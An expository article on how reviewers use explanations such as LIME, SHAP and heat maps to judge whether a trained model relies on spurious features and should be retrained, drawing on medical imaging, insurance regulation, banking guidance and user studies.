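# Using explanations to decide whether a trained model should be retrained

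## What is decided when explanations are used to review a trained model?

Reviewers of a trained model have to decide whether to use it as it is, change it or abandon it. They may be developers, experts in the field where the model will be used, independent validators or regulators. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match recorded answers, and the result is often too complicated for a person to read. So before the model goes into use, reviewers examine explanations of its predictions, which summarise what in the input led to each output, and ask whether the model relies on sensible things.

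Test scores alone don't settle whether a model should be retrained. Developers normally hold back some of their data from training and count how often the finished model is right on it. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a case in which this check fails badly. They arranged 433 real chest X-rays so that, in both the training and the held-out data, every enlarged heart was imaged with a beam entering the front of the chest and every normal heart with a beam entering the back. Their model scored 97.9% on the held-out images, but got only 21 right out of 53 images with the pairing reversed.

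No amount of held-out data from the same source would have exposed this. In that data, the beam entered at the front in every image that shows an enlarged heart and in no others, so a model that detects beam direction gets the same score as a model that detects disease.

Zhang and colleagues created the perfect pairing themselves; the public collection they drew on does not have it. But the COVID-19 detectors of 2020 had much the same fault unintentionally. Several teams took their positive X-rays from one collection, gathered from journal figures and websites, and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models in the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), and the models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. *Evaluation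 Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) observes that a headline score measures how well a model predicts, not what evidence it used.

External test data (data from a different source) caught the fault here, but it can miss others. DeGrave and colleagues point out that beam direction and a patient's sex are recognisable at any hospital, so a model that exploits them will pass both tests if they correlate with the disease in both places. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) reports a similar problem in question answering. For most of the datasets that researchers use as external tests, a model trained on that dataset relied on the original dataset's shortcuts at least as much as a model trained on the original did. Reviewers use explanations to look for the faults that external tests miss.

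### What can be wrong with the features

A feature is one piece of input that a model can use, such as a patient's age, a word or an image region. A spurious feature predicts the answer in the collected data but has no dependable link to it where the model will be used. Beam direction was a spurious feature. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes another standard example, chest drains. Doctors insert drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a model can find collapsed lungs by finding drains, and may then miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

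Data leakage is a related fault, in which training or test data contain information that won't legitimately be available when the model makes real predictions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) cites a case where patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the outcome. Leakage is common, and Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists 648 affected papers across 30 fields as of May 2024.

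Some kinds of leakage inflate a score more than others. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran 600 paired comparisons and measured the change in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Replacing categories with averages computed partly from the test answers added 2.42 percentage points. Copying a fifth of the test examples into the training data added 1.52, and rescaling the features using the whole dataset added nothing measurable. The copied examples matter for reviewers because an explanation wouldn't reveal them. A duplicated patient has ordinary features, so nothing would stand out in a list of influential features the way an ID number does.

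A proxy feature carries much of the same information as another feature and can stand in for it. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, Roy (2026) found an example in a widely used dataset of telephone customers, where a customer's total charges are almost exactly the months of service multiplied by the monthly charge. Deleting total charges changed accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, yet SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, ranked it ninth in influence. Roy treats that ranking as misleading. Another reading is that SHAP was right about the model, which used total charges when it had them but didn't need them. Either way, a reviewer who objects to the feature and deletes it changes little besides the list of features.

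A model can also contain information without relying on it. According to *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026), models often group tissue images by medical centre more than by tissue type. This is a reason to suspect that their predictions depend on the centre, but *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that a model's predictions may not depend on the hospital even if the hospital can be identified from its internal representation.

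### What reviewers look at

The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which scores each feature by how much it contributed to a prediction. For a loan application, it might give salary a large positive score and age a small negative one. For images, the scores usually appear as a heat map over the picture. DeGrave and colleagues' heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but also the image edges and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, which differed in style between the two collections.

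*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys several alternatives. Some methods list influential training examples, so that the loan officer sees which past applicants most supported the decision. Others score how much a named concept such as "steady employment" counted, where the raw features may be too fine-grained to mean anything. Others summarise the whole model as a set of rules.

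All of these are typically post hoc explanations, computed after training for a model that people can't read directly. Additive models are different. Their output is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature or pair of features:

output = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(salary) + f₁₂(age, salary)

A reviewer can plot each curve and see, for example, how the estimated risk of default rises and falls with age. Because the curves are the model itself, they describe it accurately, and anyone who disagrees with a curve can redraw it. The best-known discovery made this way is that a pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

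### How LIME produces an attribution

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, works on any model, and its steps are simple. In an invented example, a company's model estimates the probability that a customer's message is a complaint, and it outputs 0.95 for "Slow rude staff at Leeds".

LIME first perturbs the input, deleting words at random to make many variants of the message. It then queries the model by running every variant through it and recording the output. Each variant gets a weight according to its nearness to the original, so a variant missing one word counts for far more than a variant with one word left. Six of the variants might look like this:

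| Variant | Model's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Slow rude staff at Leeds | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Slow rude staff at | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Slow staff at Leeds | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| rude at Leeds | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Slow staff | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| at | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Each variant's weight is π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original (for text, one minus the cosine similarity of the two word lists) and σ controls how quickly the weight decreases with distance. The table uses σ = 0.25.

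Finally LIME fits a short linear model to the outputs. It selects at most K words and gives them the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the original model's output for variant z and g(z) is the linear model's. With K = 3 the result is

g = 0.10 + 0.50 × Leeds + 0.20 × rude + 0.15 × slow

with each word counting as 1 if present and 0 if absent. This reproduces every row of the table exactly, which real models hardly ever allow. If the model had reacted to "rude" only in the company of "staff", for instance, the fit would have spread the effect over both words and been wrong about variants containing just one of them.

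The reviewer sees three words and three numbers, with "Leeds" at the top. Whether this is a fault depends on facts outside the model. If Leeds was the only branch that logged its complaints, the word is a spurious feature. If the Leeds branch really is very bad, the word is evidence, though it may stop being so if the branch changes, for example under a new manager.

For images, LIME does the same thing with patches of similar pixels, greying some of them out. This limits what it can express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", it is responding to the whole picture, which a list of patches can't convey. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models restricted to ten features per prediction, where they knew which features the models used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. This is encouraging, but the models were simple, and more complex models are the ones that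 most need explaining.

### One prediction or the whole model

The linear fit above holds only near one message, so Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably in use. The first kind of trust matters to a doctor treating a patient. A reviewer deciding whether to retrain has to judge the model as a whole, and a handful of sensible-looking explanations isn't enough for that, because the fault may lie in cases nobody examined.

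The method chooses which cases to show the reviewer. It explains a large number of predictions and gives each feature an importance that grows with how often and how strongly it appears in those explanations. It then picks a few cases that together cover as much of that importance as possible, skipping cases that repeat what the reviewer has already seen. This helps when the reviewer has limited time, but it only surfaces features that appear in the data the reviewer has.

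Much of the evidence about whether explanations help concerns single predictions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions. This is discouraging for someone like a doctor, who uses an explanation to decide about one patient, but it doesn't carry over directly to people reviewing a model, who can compare many explanations and take their time.

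### Faithful, plausible, sound

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts two terms from Jacovi and Goldberg that help to separate the reviewer's questions. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, and it comes in degrees. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in a review mostly means how well it matches what they expect from their domain knowledge.

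An explanation can be faithful without being convincing, or the reverse. The "Leeds" explanation is faithful but looks odd. Language models provide many examples of convincing explanations that are unfaithful, because the reasoning they write before an answer can omit something that affected it. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects studies that found this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can hide a spurious correlation from a reviewer.

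Neither term describes the model itself, so a third is useful. A model is *sound* if the features it relies on will keep their link to the answer where the model will be used. Even a perfectly faithful explanation only shows what the model relies on, so the reviewer has to judge separately whether the model is sound. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a stricter point, that two models can track a phenomenon equally well, each with a faithful explanation, while only one of them is organised the way the phenomenon is. That difference would matter to a scientist, but probably not to a lender, as long as the predictions hold up next year.

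An explanation's plausibility is weak evidence, at least about whether an individual prediction is correct. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined 303,768 decisions by each of two image models on X-rays from hospitals in the United States and Vietnam. They scored each heat map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest. At the training hospital, when a randomly chosen correct positive finding was compared with a randomly chosen wrong one, the correct one had the more chest-centred map 48% of the time for one model and 52% for the other, about what chance would give. The model's own confidence was higher for the correct finding 65% and 66% of the time. At the Vietnamese hospitals, the heat maps did better for one of the models, at 62%, but confidence was still more accurate.

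The concentration of a heat map on the chest is a crude substitute for a radiologist's judgement of the map. A map that fails to identify wrong predictions might still show what the model relies on in general, as maps highlighting the left and right markers did for COVID-19.

### Four cases and what the errors cost

Putting plausibility and soundness together gives four cases. Suppose the reviewer simply follows the look of the explanation:

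| | Sound model | Unsound model |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible explanation | Approves it, rightly | Approves it, and a faulty model goes into use |
| Implausible explanation | Changes or rejects it for no good reason | Changes or rejects it, rightly |

The two errors harm different people. Approving an unsound model harms its users and the people it makes predictions about, often without their noticing. An expert who later sees the model's outputs may not catch the bad ones. Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but they abandoned correct judgements for wrong advice at a rate of 7%.

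Needlessly changing a sound model wastes developers' time and may reduce the model's accuracy. The change may also remove a true pattern that the experts didn't know about. This loss is the hardest to notice because such a pattern at first looks exactly like a spurious one.

Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation is worth whatever improvement it brings to some specified decision, and that to measure this one has to write down the possible actions, the possible states of the world and the value of each combination. This is easy to do for the reviewer in a simplified form. Let *p* be the probability, after seeing the explanations, that the model is unsound. Let *A* be the cost of approving an unsound model and *B* the cost of changing a sound one. On average approval costs *pA* and change costs (1 − *p*)*B*, assuming that the change works. Change is therefore the better choice whenever

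*p* > B / (A + B)

If a faulty model would do twenty times as much harm as an unnecessary round of retraining, the reviewer should retrain when the probability that the model is faulty exceeds 1/21, or just under 5%. At that threshold, the reviewer should act on explanations that are only mildly strange. If the two harms are equal, the reviewer should retrain only when the model is more likely faulty than not.

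Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from those two things and can't add information to them. When people do benefit from an explanation, it is because they can't process the input and prediction unaided. I think something similar holds for model review, where no attribution method could have revealed which branch logged its complaints.

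 The reviewer has to bring that fact to the table.

### What the reviewer can do

In practice there are more options than approving and changing, and reviewers often combine them.

- Approve the model, perhaps only for the kinds of cases that the review covered.
- Investigate further. DeGrave and colleagues did not stop at heat maps. They swapped the left and right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray, and the predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. A test like this can show that an explanation was wrong, which staring at the explanation can't.
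- Edit the trained model directly. In EluciDebug, an email sorter that Teso and colleagues describe, users see how much each word counts towards "work" or "personal" and adjust the weights themselves. Redrawing a curve in an additive model is the same kind of repair.
- Remove a feature and retrain, meaning run the training again without it. This suits a leaked ID number, and crowd workers did it with words in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup experiment. It does little when a proxy feature remains, as with the telephone customers' total charges.
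- Change the data or the training settings and retrain. Zhang and colleagues trained an image model to associate a small marker with cars, then continued training on images of other things bearing the same marker. The share of predictions that changed when they added the marker fell from 0.335 to about 0.10. The same images without the marker achieved much less. Among the settings, developers can add an explanation penalty, a term in the training objective that punishes the model when its explanation departs from a stated expectation.
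- Reject the model. This may be the only honest choice when the spurious feature and the answer coincide perfectly in the data, as the source of the X-ray and the diagnosis did for COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues note that a popular family of methods, which trains a model to ignore where its data came from, is no use in that situation, because ignoring the source would mean ignoring the diagnosis too. Someone has to go and collect better X-rays.

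## How do reviewers judge whether an explanation fits what is known about the domain?

Every remedy begins when someone decides that an explanation is implausible. In *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) use the term "semantic validation" for comparing explanations with experts' own understanding of the problem. Separate experiments test whether people who judge explanations this way can recognise a model that will fail.

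### What reviewers compare

The simplest check is whether the features in the explanation are the ones that ought to matter. Krause and colleagues worked for a year with a team at NYU Langone Medical Center. The team's model used patients' medication to predict whether the hospital would admit them. For each patient, Krause and colleagues looked for the smallest set of drugs whose removal from the record would reverse the prediction, then grouped patients who shared the same set. The experts wanted to see the model use different drugs for different kinds of patient, such as an anti-nausea drug and saline for one group and antibiotics for another. They also wanted to know how often the predictions for each group were right, since a sensible set of drugs can still produce bad predictions.

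A feature can belong in a model and still push predictions the wrong way. Asthma is a reasonable feature for a pneumonia model, and a reviewer reading only a list of features would have passed it, but the direction of its effect looked wrong. US insurance regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), check direction explicitly. In NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022), a guide to reviewing models built from decision trees, they ask that the plot for each variable agree with the direction they would expect.

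Some effects have no single direction. A motor insurer would expect claims to fall as young drivers get older and to rise again in old age, so the reviewer needs to see the whole curve. An additive model supplies its own curves. For other models, a common substitute is the partial dependence plot. To find the height of the plot at forty years of driving experience, an analyst sets experience to forty for every driver in the data, runs the model and averages the predictions. Some of those drivers are eighteen, and nobody knows what a sensible model should predict for an eighteen-year-old with forty years of experience. NAIC warns regulators about this problem, which arises because the calculation treats each feature as independent of the others. A strange bend in the curve may therefore come entirely from impossible combinations of age and experience.

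Reviewers also compare the sizes of effects. If a car's colour counts for more than the driver's accident record, something is probably wrong, even if both effects run in the expected direction. Low scores are harder to interpret, since a variable can score low merely because a correlated one carries the same information. The order of the list also matters, because people can't weigh everything on it. In the opinion paper *Model Review*, Menzies (2023) cites psychological research suggesting that short-term memory holds as few as four to seven items. Reviewers may therefore overlook a spurious feature ranked twentieth.

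For images, reviewers check whether the heat map covers the parts of the picture that should matter. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepFuse, a tool that automates part of this check with an object detector that recognises 80 kinds of object. The user ticks the relevant kinds, such as "person" for a model that classifies people by gender, and the tool sorts heat maps into reasonable and unreasonable according to what they cover. The user can overrule it. This saves a lot of work, but only for objects that the detector recognises. It could flag a heat map that covers a snowboard, which some models have used as evidence that a person is a man, but it has no category for the left and right markers on an X-ray. For text, reviewers can compare the highlighted words with those a human reader would have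 marked.

### Putting a number on the match

Reviewers who want more than an impression can score how well an explanation agrees with what is known about the domain. For example, an actuary might write down the attributions they expect for five features of a motor insurance model before looking at the actual ones.

| Feature | Expected effect on claims | Expected rank | Model's effect | Model's rank |
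|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past accidents | Raises | 1 | Raises | 2 |
| Annual mileage | Raises | 2 | Raises | 1 |
| Years licensed | Lowers | 3 | Lowers | 4 |
| Car's value | Raises | 4 | Raises | 5 |
| Late payments | Raises | 5 | Lowers | 3 |

Four of the five effects have the expected sign, so the sign agreement is 80%. For rank agreement, the usual measure is Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

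where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. It runs from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. Here the differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 8, and ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. A third measure is the overlap between the two lists of the top three features. The lists share past accidents and mileage and contain four different features in all, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

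The row that matters most, late payment, doesn't stand out in any of these numbers. The model predicts lower claims for drivers who pay late, and late payment is its third most influential feature. A reviewer should ask about that whatever the averages are.

Overlap works the same way for images, with areas in place of lists. Suppose a radiologist outlines 400 pixels of diseased lung and the brightest part of a heat map covers 600 pixels, of which 300 lie inside the outline. The two areas together cover 700 pixels, so the overlap is 300/700, or 0.43. A second heat map, with 200 bright pixels of which 180 lie inside the outline, has an overlap of 180/420, which is also 0.43. The first map covers most of the disease but has half its bright area outside the outline, while the second is almost entirely on the disease but misses more than half of it. If the worry is that the model uses something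 outside the lung, the second map is far more reassuring, and the reviewer would do better to report the share of the bright area that falls inside the outline, which is 50% for the first map and 90% for the second. All these scores also depend on the cut-off for "bright", since a lower cut-off enlarges the bright area.

I know of no pass mark for any of these measures.

*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop where 33 engineers, designers, lawyers and policymakers discussed explanations, and reports no consensus even among specialists on how to evaluate an explanation. A team can automate the comparison between an explanation and published findings, but it still has to decide how much agreement is enough.

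### Desired and prohibited features

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, wrote down a simple rule for how people make this judgement. They divide the features into three groups. Reviewers expect to see the desired features, expect not to see the prohibited ones, and don't mind either way about the ambivalent ones. An explanation is acceptable if it shows the desired features and omits the prohibited ones. The rule predicts that a reviewer will trust the model when

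explanation is acceptable **and** fidelity ≥ a minimum level

where fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation, used as a model in its own right, gives the same answer as the real model.

One study tested this on bail decisions. Judges in the United States decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, and a model can help by predicting who will flee or commit another crime. The data covered about 32,000 defendants released on bail between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features each. The reviewers were 47 law students, 16 of whom reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and the rest some familiarity. When asked to sort the features, they most often named race and gender as ones to leave out, and they most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failure to appear in court.

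Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two desired features. It was correct on about 83% of held-out cases. They showed 41 of the students either the model itself, which was a readable set of rules, or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
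|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. Their answers depended mostly on whether they saw race and gender, and the reasons they wrote down are consistent with this. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently didn't deter them.

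The results only partly fit the rule. Under the rule, reviewers should reject the second explanation because it omits the desired features, yet 70% of those who saw it trusted the model. It looks more as if reviewers reject explanations that contain prohibited features, while desired features only increase their trust. Even that increase may be due to chance, because the 41 people were split into four groups of about ten, and the difference between 70% and 88% could reflect the answers of one or two students. The difference between 10% and 70% is much harder to attribute to chance.

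High fidelity did not protect the students, because it measures only whether an explanation matches the model's answers, not whether it describes how the model reaches them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a small example. A model predicts yes whenever x₂ is at least zero, and in the data x₁ always equals x₂. The explanation "yes whenever x₁ is at least zero" then has perfect fidelity because it matches every prediction, but it isn't faithful because it leaves out x₂, the feature the model uses.

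The study also leaves open whether the model was unsound. The researchers counted it as untrustworthy because students who saw its rules didn't trust it, so their ground truth was a human judgement about features. This makes sense for race, because the objection to using it is moral and legal and would stand even if race predicted the outcome well. It would make less sense for a feature that people reject only because they doubt it predicts the outcome.

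In a follow-up, the six remaining students could explore different explanations of the same model, for instance by asking how it treats defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people can't establish much, but the result suggests that a reviewer who cares about a particular feature should ask about it directly, and not assume the model ignores it because a summary leaves it out.

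### How practitioners decide

Before building DeepFuse, Sun and colleagues interviewed five engineers who develop image models and use heat maps. The engineers would pick some images, look at the maps, form a suspicion and look for more cases like it. None described working from a list of desired features. One wanted to check the map for every image but normally checked only those the model had got wrong, or fewer. Another, whose model had more than 4,000 categories, looked at only a few major ones.

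Reviewers can save time by checking only the model's mistakes, but they would miss the fault in the heart X-rays, where the model got nearly all the held-out images right for a bad reason. One of the engineers was uncomfortable ignoring the cases the model got right.

When the engineers found an odd map, they often relied on "gut feeling" to decide whether it mattered. One compared using good and bad examples to cherry-picking, because nobody could tell whether the examples represented a real pattern or noise. Another complained that there was no measure of how much the odd cases mattered across the whole dataset.

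Random sampling would address part of that complaint. If an engineer draws 50 images at random and finds one unreasonable map, the share in the whole dataset could plausibly be from well below 1% to about 11%. If all 50 maps look fine, the share could still be as high as about 6%. These ranges are wide, but the engineer can narrow them by sampling more images. They don't apply to images chosen because they looked suspicious, which is how the interviewees did most of their searching.

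An odd map also didn't always lead to action. One engineer described looking at mistakes where the map was "totally unreasonable" and learning nothing about how to fix them. Another would care less about improving the maps if doing so didn't improve accuracy. We can't tell how common these habits are from five people recruited through a company notice and personal contacts. Their complaints are still specific enough to be useful, and the one about noise applies to anyone who reviews a model by looking at examples.

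### What insurance regulators ask

Insurance regulators have to be more explicit because an insurer may dispute their decision. In many US states, an insurer that wants to use a model to set car or home premiums files it with the state regulator. NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020) advises regulators to obtain a rational explanation of why an increase in each variable should raise or lower the predicted outcome. The explanation should go beyond showing a correlation, but the insurer doesn't have to prove causation. If the insurer can't offer such an explanation, the regulator may examine the variable more closely, but the variable isn't automatically removed.

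One of NAIC's examples is an insurer that uses data on murder or theft to predict wind damage. The insurer itself would need to support that choice and explain it to the regulator, even if there is a possible explanation, such as that crime and wind damage both vary with the age and upkeep of buildings.

This example also shows the test's weakness, which is that people are good at inventing reasons. NAIC partly guards against this by suggesting that regulators ask which variables the company tried and rejected. It points out that a p-value of 0.001 is much weaker evidence for a variable if the company picked it as the best of 1,000 similar ones. About one in 1,000 useless variables would do that well by chance, and someone could still write a reasonable explanation of why it matters.

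The priority of the request depends on the type of model. In a presentation for regulators, NAIC (2024) explains that it grades each item from level 1, which a regulator needs to begin the review, to level 4, which is for concerns that everything else has failed to resolve. For generalised linear models, in which each variable has a visible coefficient, the rational explanation is at level 3, for cases where concerns have already come up. For tree-based models, NAIC moved it to level 1 and added a request for at least one plot per variable, probably because nobody can read the direction of an effect from hundreds of trees.

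The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, an insurers' trade body, objected to this kind of test in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*. It argued that a draft of the 2020 paper would make regulators demand, with no basis in law, that every rating factor be causal or intuitive. The adopted text doesn't require proof of causation and leaves each state's legal standards unchanged. But a demand for intuitive reasons might still exclude a true pattern if a variable predicts claims reliably and nobody knows why.

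States have adapted the idea. Arizona DIFI, the state's insurance department, asks insurers in its February 2024 *Predictive Modeling Checklist* to explain why each variable would plausibly affect insurance risk. The 2020 paper was still in use when NAIC (2025) attached it to a manual for the staff who help states with reviews. Those staff write technical reports, but the state decides whether to accept a model or any variable in it, without a recommendation from them.

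### What bank supervisors mean by conceptual soundness

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance for banks, SR 11-7, with a joint text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). One of the other two, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also used its *Model Risk Management* (2026) to withdraw its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

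The new guidance still includes a check of conceptual soundness. Validators examine how the developers designed, built and tested the model, including their assumptions, qualitative judgements and choice of data. For some models, they can evaluate the theory behind the design. For others, the Federal Reserve suggests that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical, so explanations substitute for theory when there isn't much theory to examine. The guidance doesn't specify which measures to use or how closely their results should match expectations.

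Conceptual soundness concerns the quality of the reasoning and evidence behind a model, which is not quite the same as the model being *sound* in the sense used earlier. A well-reasoned model can still rely on a relationship that stops holding next year. The guidance covers that risk separately, by comparing predictions with real outcomes and monitoring the model in use.

Supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC announced that the agencies planned to request information on how banks use AI, including those two kinds.

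### Whose knowledge counts

All these checks depend on what the reviewer expects, so it matters who the reviewer is. Banks and insurers address this partly by separating the people who build a model from the people who judge it. The Federal Reserve calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get the model changed. Menzies similarly argues, on grounds of fairness, that a second group should be able to criticise and modify what the first group built. Expertise can be scarce, however. According to NAIC, many state insurance departments have no actuaries of their own, and a variable that is unfamiliar to the reviewer may be routine to a specialist.

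The people a model makes predictions about also have expectations. Bhatt and colleagues point out that doctors and rental applicants probably have views about which attributes should matter to decisions in their own cases, and that an explanation naming the attributes behind a decision lets them object. They won't always agree with the professionals. A landlord may think a gap in employment is obviously relevant, but an applicant who took a year off to look after a parent may disagree.

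Adding up votes can conceal this disagreement. Suppose ten experts consider whether a bail model should use home ownership. If five want it in, as a sign of ties to the area, and five want it out, as a stand-in for wealth, the average is the same as if all ten were indifferent. A reviewer who then labels the feature "ambivalent" loses the most useful information the experts gave, which is that they disagree and why. Lakkaraju and Bastani mostly avoided the problem by using only the two most popular features from each end of the students' list. That was reasonable for an experiment, but a real reviewer also has to deal with the features in between.

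It helps to find out what the experts disagree about. Data can help if they disagree about whether home owners are more likely to return to court. The Federal Reserve recommends comparing predictions with outcomes to test the quality of expert judgement where a model depends heavily on it. Data on court attendance won't settle a disagreement about whether it is fair to jail people for renting, but the law sometimes settles such questions. Some states object to insurers' use of education or occupation, for example, so their regulators don't need to ask whether those features predict claims.

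When the published research on a feature is mixed, either direction of effect is consistent with it, so the direction is weak evidence about the model. Leaving that feature out of the score is the honest choice, but it can change the result a lot. In the motor insurance example, leaving out late payments raises the sign agreement from 80% to 100%. A reviewer who decides which expectations are firm only after seeing the attributions can therefore get almost any score they like. Writing down the expectations first, along with the experts' confidence in each, removes most of that freedom.

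The confidence matters because it determines how much a surprise should count. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has learned a faulty effect for some feature, and that a faulty effect is equally likely to point either way. The explanation is faithful and shows the opposite of what the experts expected. If experts are right about such directions 95% of the time, the probability of a fault rises to

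(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

If they are right only 60% of the time, the 0.05 becomes 0.40 and the probability rises to just 2.5%. With the earlier threshold of about 5%, the first reviewer should retrain the model and the second should leave it alone.

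## Do explanations help people recognise a model that will fail?

In the bail study, the explanation hid the features reviewers objected to, so they trusted a model they would otherwise have rejected. A fairer test is to show people explanations that hide nothing, for a model with a known fault, and see whether they notice the fault. Explanations did well in the best-known tests of this kind, which date from 2016, but they have mostly done worse since.

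### The early successes

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two such tests when they introduced LIME. In one, a model had to tell posts in a Christianity newsgroup from posts in an atheism newsgroup. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, partly because it relied on words unrelated to religion. The word "Posting", which comes from message headers, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The model also used the names of frequent posters. The researchers trained another version after deleting many such features by hand, then tested both versions on 819 web pages about each subject.

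| | Held-out posts | External web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned model | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by the held-out score would pick the original model, but it did little better than chance on the web pages. The participants were crowd workers who knew something about religion but weren't machine learning experts. Each saw six posts, with up to six influential words per post for each model, and said which model would do better in the real world. They usually picked the cleaned model. They did much better when software chose posts that covered the most influential words than when it chose posts at random.

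This task was easier than a real review. The crowd workers compared two models, so they only had to decide which list of words looked worse, whereas a reviewer often has only one model. The better model was still wrong on 31% of the web pages, and workers could pick it without realising this.

For the other test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image model. They gave it 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to call an animal a wolf if there was snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the model called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky.

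| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

That is a large change, but some of it may have come from looking at the same ten pictures twice. There was no comparison group to rule this out. Most of the students distrusted the model before they saw any explanation.

The flaws in both tests were easy to see and describe, because nobody needs special training to know that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf or that the word "Posting" doesn't make a writer an atheist.

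### Larger tests of the same idea

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the wolf test with 242 people and proper comparison groups. They asked participants to predict the model's answers for new pictures, rather than say whether they trusted it. These predictions are hard to make without realising that the model relies on the background. Participants studied five pictures along with the model's answers, predicted its answers for seven more without seeing any explanations, and then repeated this twice with new pictures. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so recognising a husky didn't help participants predict them.

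In the last round, people who had studied the pictures without heat maps correctly predicted 62.9% of the model's answers. Those who had studied them with Grad-CAM, a common kind of heat map, correctly predicted 84.1%. Another group saw maps that marked whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the model, and got 61.4%. The real heat maps therefore did more than make people pay attention. Three of the six kinds tested gave a statistically significant improvement, so the 2016 result seems to be real.

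Heat maps didn't help people with a model that had a subtler problem. Colin and colleagues tested six kinds on a standard image model that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes, and none helped people predict its answers. They suggest that this is because a heat map shows which part of an image affects the answer, but not which feature of that part matters. If the map highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the answer depends on the ear's width or its point. Consistent with this, heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, but this is a correlation across three sets of images, so it isn't conclusive. Standard measures of the maps' faithfulness didn't predict which ones would help.

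González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, found a similar limit with text. In their study, 48 crowd workers compared the words that two models had relied on to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then chose the better model. One bad model followed an absurd rule, answering with the passage's first occurrence of the question's last word. People picked the better model 89% of the time with one attribution method and 95% with another. The researchers then replaced the absurd model with a smaller ordinary one that scored about 20 points below the good one. People still chose correctly 85% of the time with the first method, but only 52% with the second, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

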